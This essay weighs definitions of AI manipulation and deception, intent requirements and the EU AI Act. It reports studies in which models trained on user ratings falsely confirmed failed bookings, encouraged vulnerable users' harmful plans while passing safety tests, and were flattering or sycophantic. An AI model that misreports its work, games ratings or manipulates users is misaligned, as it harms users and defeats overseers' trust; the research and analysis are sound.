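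Judging whether influence is harmful requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. People change their minds without AI too, so someone has to choose a baseline, and that choice is partly moral. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that chooses maths exercises to improve pupils' understanding.

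### What "as if" adds

Franklin and colleagues quote a definition under which a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" and does so intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" remove any claim about what happens inside the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise separates an "as-if" description of a system's goals from the evidence for stronger attributions.

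The phrase doesn't specify how closely the behaviour has to match. A companion app that merely copies begging lovers from fiction would act as if it were pursuing long sessions at most farewells, so we need to specify which cases count. One test is whether the pleas stop when the user is certain to stay. Carroll and colleagues suggest another test: whether the system adapts to maintain or increase its influence. An app that switched to flattery with users who ignored its guilt trips would count under this test.

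Once someone has specified such tests, the experiments are the same with or without the words "as if". Dennett's followers could drop "as if" when describing a system that passed, since they think there is nothing more to having an aim, but Keshet would keep it.

A system pursues an outcome, such as the user staying, so "incentive" is also the wrong word for what it pursues. A recommender that kept an aim from earlier training could manipulate people even if its current task gave it no incentive to.

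### One false booking and three definitions

Definitions of deception divide over intent too. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets out a causal definition from earlier work by Ward and others. A system *S* deceives a person *T* about a statement φ if

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* has a false belief about φ, and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

On this definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one does not share. The formal version refers to *T*'s decision because beliefs are inferred from behaviour. Taken literally, that wording is too broad. Suppose a companion app intentionally gets a user to stay, and she stays partly because she wrongly thinks the last bus leaves at midnight. If the app has no view about buses, it meets all three conditions, so it counts as deceiving her about the bus even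 though it never mentioned it. The definition should require the system to intend the false belief itself.

The traditional definition of lying also requires intent, though Augustine at one time held that knowingly saying something false was enough. That definition would count people who tell jokes as liars. The researchers who dropped intent when studying lies by language models in effect returned to a definition of this kind.

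Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define deception functionally, without requiring intention, in their survey of the field, *AI Deception*. A system's signal is deceptive if it leads someone to a belief that differs from the system's own, the person then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. To exclude errors that happen to benefit the system, they add that the pattern must be reproducible and look learned or optimised.

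The definitions disagree about an assistant like those Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained in 2024. It tries to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. It then tells the user that the booking went through. The table gives four possible explanations.

| Why the assistant says the booking went through | Lying, without a requirement of intent | Functional deception | Intentional deception |
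|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the error message | No | No | No |
| It registered the error but copied the usual last line of a booking conversation | Yes | No | No |
| It registered the error, but training taught it to confirm bookings because users who believed it gave good ratings | Yes | Yes | No |
| It registered the error and says this so that the user will believe it and give a good rating, as training taught it to do | Yes | Yes | Yes |

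The user has no ticket in any of these cases. The third explanation matters most in practice, because training on ratings could easily produce such a habit, and the functional and intentional definitions give different results for it.

The functional definition does not require intention, but it does require another mental state, belief, so it offers little to anyone who doubts that language models believe things. It also compares the user's belief with the system's belief rather than with the facts, so a system that was wrong about the error could deceive a user into believing something true.

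### Indifference to the truth

An assistant that hasn't kept track of whether a booking went through might also say that it did. Harry Frankfurt called statements made without regard to their truth "bullshit". Unlike liars, who have to pay attention to the truth to hide it, bullshitters say whatever suits them.

Some philosophers argue that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit, including the true parts. Neon Vagabond's blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary* quotes their argument at length and disputes much of it. The post describes two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound well informed.

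The argument for the soft version has two cases. If a chatbot has no intentions, then it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they are to produce convincing text, because that is what it was built for. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth. The blog's objection to the first case is that only something that can care about the truth can be indifferent to it. A Ouija board spells out messages, but nobody accuses it of bullshitting. The second case leaves out later stages of training, which reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming.

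Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, defends the more modest claim that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and that suitable guardrails can prevent this. On that view, how much a chatbot bullshits depends on how its developers made it, and researchers can try to measure it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) does so with an index of indifference to truth and with 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. Fine-tuning on human feedback made the problem significantly worse. Prompting the models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. These results show that training affects what models write, and they suggest that human ratings gave the models an incentive to sound good rather than be accurate. They do not show intent, but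 soft bullshit does not require it.

The argument for the hard version is that training selected for chatbots that write as a person would, so their function is to pass for someone with beliefs and an agenda. But imitating human prose is different from trying to be mistaken for a human. If a chatbot were trying to pass for a person, it should write differently once the reader made clear that they knew it was a machine. An ordinary assistant would probably keep writing in the same fluent way. A companion chatbot whose prompt tells it to claim to be human is more plausibly trying to pass for a person, though the intention might belong to whoever wrote the prompt.

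### Arguments for and against requiring intent

Carroll and colleagues explain that if a definition of manipulation omits intent, even a single accident would count. A reinforcement-learning agent tries out many actions during training, and one of them might happen to be covert, harmful and rewarded. Many honest mistakes, such as misreading an error message, might also count as manipulation.

An intention to influence someone isn't enough to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A chatbot that gives accurate reasons to stop smoking may be trying to change the user's behaviour just as much as one that invents reasons, but they differ in the means they will use. Researchers could test this with simulated users who already know all the accurate reasons and still want to smoke. A chatbot that turned to false claims or guilt would be manipulative in a way that one that accepted the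 refusal would not. A definition of manipulation therefore needs to specify an intention to influence someone by giving them a false belief or exploiting a weakness.

Knowing whether a system has such an intention also helps predict what it will do. If an assistant confirms bookings out of habit, it may stop when the developer penalises confirmations that follow an error, but an assistant that aims at good ratings may look for another way to get them.

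The main argument against requiring intent is that harm does not depend on it. The traveller is stranded whichever row of the table is correct. Intent is also hard to prove. A company that shows every customer a different message may not be able to recover what it showed. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent in AI systems or how much should be required. They report that most US law on deceptive trading does not require intent, but that courts still treat it as key evidence. In financial regulation, market manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK.

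Requiring intent might also let designers escape responsibility. A company could train its model to lengthen sessions, avoid examining what the model had learned, and then deny that its product manipulates anyone. Carroll and colleagues reject that excuse, which works only if the law has no other basis for holding the company responsible. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks people can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, if they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how. A company that wants longer sessions and doesn't care how its model produces them fits this description well. Its aim would also be much easier to find, in business plans and training records, than an aim inside a neural network.

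### Behaviour that training selected

The functional definition, which Chen and colleagues base on the study of animal signals, suggests a position between these two. Harmless hoverflies have a wasp's stripes because birds mistook their ancestors for wasps and left them alone, though no hoverfly intends to fool a bird. Similarly, one could say that a chatbot manipulates its users if training selected its behaviour because that behaviour influenced them.

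Chen and colleagues list three signs: the signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, it recurs reliably in similar contexts, and controlled experiments show that it changes people's beliefs and behavior in ways that benefit the system. A plea copied from novels could easily satisfy the last two, so the first is the most informative. A developer could get better evidence by repeating the training, with one assistant trained on ratings from users who can't see booking errors and another on ratings from users who can. If only the first assistant learned to give false confirmations, training must have selected them because users believed them.

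This view deals with accidents without requiring anyone to find an aim inside the model, and it points to evidence the company already has. But it does not cover manipulation that a model copied from its training text or that someone requested in a prompt. It also explains only how a behaviour arose, which is a limited guide to what the system will do when circumstances change.

### Training on users' ratings

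The most detailed evidence about selection comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained for safety, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. Then they trained it on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

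Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. When a booking failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though it had never tried, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea in this weather. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 developed similar problems.

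In the first experiments, all the simulated users could be won over in harmful ways. Williams and colleagues then varied the share of such users in the therapy setting. Even when the share was only 2%, the model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it also targeted them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

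The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training was more effective in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

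Williams and colleagues built an incentive into the ratings, and their study shows that models can learn to exploit it through ordinary training. The users were all simulated. The researchers admit that one of their settings, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic, but they argue that it would be enough for a small minority of real users to reward such behaviour. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real human feedback led models to mislead the people rating them.

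The evidence of intent is weaker. A conditional habit, such as "agree with users who sound dependent", would lead the model to encourage harmful plans only where encouragement is rewarded, so this targeting need not be purposeful, even though it looks that way. The change from lying about bookings to discouraging them resulted from training a separate model with the filter in place, although it looks like an agent finding a way around an obstacle.

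Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before replying to two versions of the same user, one described as gullible and one as independent. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own good, and quite often it was willing to manipulate users for that reason. In rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive. They note that this would seem to be evidence of intent if the reasoning were faithful, but they do not assume it was. They compare the reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, who can find good reasons for whatever they already want to do. A more direct test would be to tell the booking assistant that the user had already submitted a good rating. If it was lying to get the rating, it should then admit the error.

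### Evidence from real users and deployed chatbots

Studies of real users are better evidence of effects than of aims. De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps established an effect on real people, and the makers' profits from longer sessions suggest that the companies had an incentive. The 2026 analysis of chat logs found only a correlation, so it does not establish an effect. Neither study shows what the models were rewarded for or what they were aiming at.

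*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a finding by Shen and colleagues that agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The incentives were part of the set-up, but the finding may still be evidence of intent, because an agent can intend what its instructions tell it to bring about, as GPT-4's hints about bananas suggested. The finding does not show that commercial chatbots have hidden aims of their own.

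Sycophancy is a harder case. Chen and colleagues class it as a form of deception and cite OpenAI's 2025 acknowledgement that some versions of GPT-4o had been too accommodating towards users. That shows how a deployed model behaved, but even by the functional definition, it deceived users only if it had a different belief from the one it encouraged. A model that praises a user's sum when it knows the sum is wrong meets that condition, while one that agrees with a user's politics may have no contrary view to conceal. To show intent, researchers would also need to test whether the flattery stopped when the user's approval was already certain.

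### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union tried to avoid some of these difficulties in its ban on manipulative AI. Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting ..." of people.

Because of the word "or", a regulator does not have to show that the system or its maker aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. For that part of the ban, it is enough to show that the system did distort it. The regulator need not prove direct or oblique intent, which matter so much in criminal law, but must still prove the other conditions. The distortion has to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that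 the conditions are cumulative and include harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The harm must be significant, and one extra evening of chatting probably is not. But a recital in the EU AI Act says that harms can accumulate, so a regulator might have a case if a companion's pleas kept a vulnerable user chatting for hundreds of evenings. The case would be much clearer if the model that encouraged simulated users to take drugs did the same to real people.

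The word "purposefully" may also require intent. Franklin and colleagues, commenting on a 2023 draft that already contained the word, proposed that a technique is purposefully manipulative if the system is rewarded for an outcome, aims at it and acts in a way that people are largely unaware of. On that reading, a regulator who avoids proving an aim under one clause still has to prove it under another. "Purposefully" could instead apply only to "manipulative". Deceptive techniques would then need no purpose, and a false booking confirmation could qualify. The purpose could also be the company's in choosing the technique, which would cover a plea that a designer wrote but less clearly one that emerged from training.

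The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) addresses this more directly by adding to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome." A provider can therefore break the rule without wanting anyone to make such material. People who use the systems break it only if they use them for that purpose.

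Under a similar rule for manipulation, the maker of a companion app would have to look for the pleas that its training was likely to produce, and could not defend itself by saying that nobody had meant them. But safeguards against manipulation are harder to assess than safeguards against abusive images, because a manipulative sentence can look like ordinary advice. In the booking experiments, the filter removed the lies, but the resulting assistant asked users whether they really wanted to travel.
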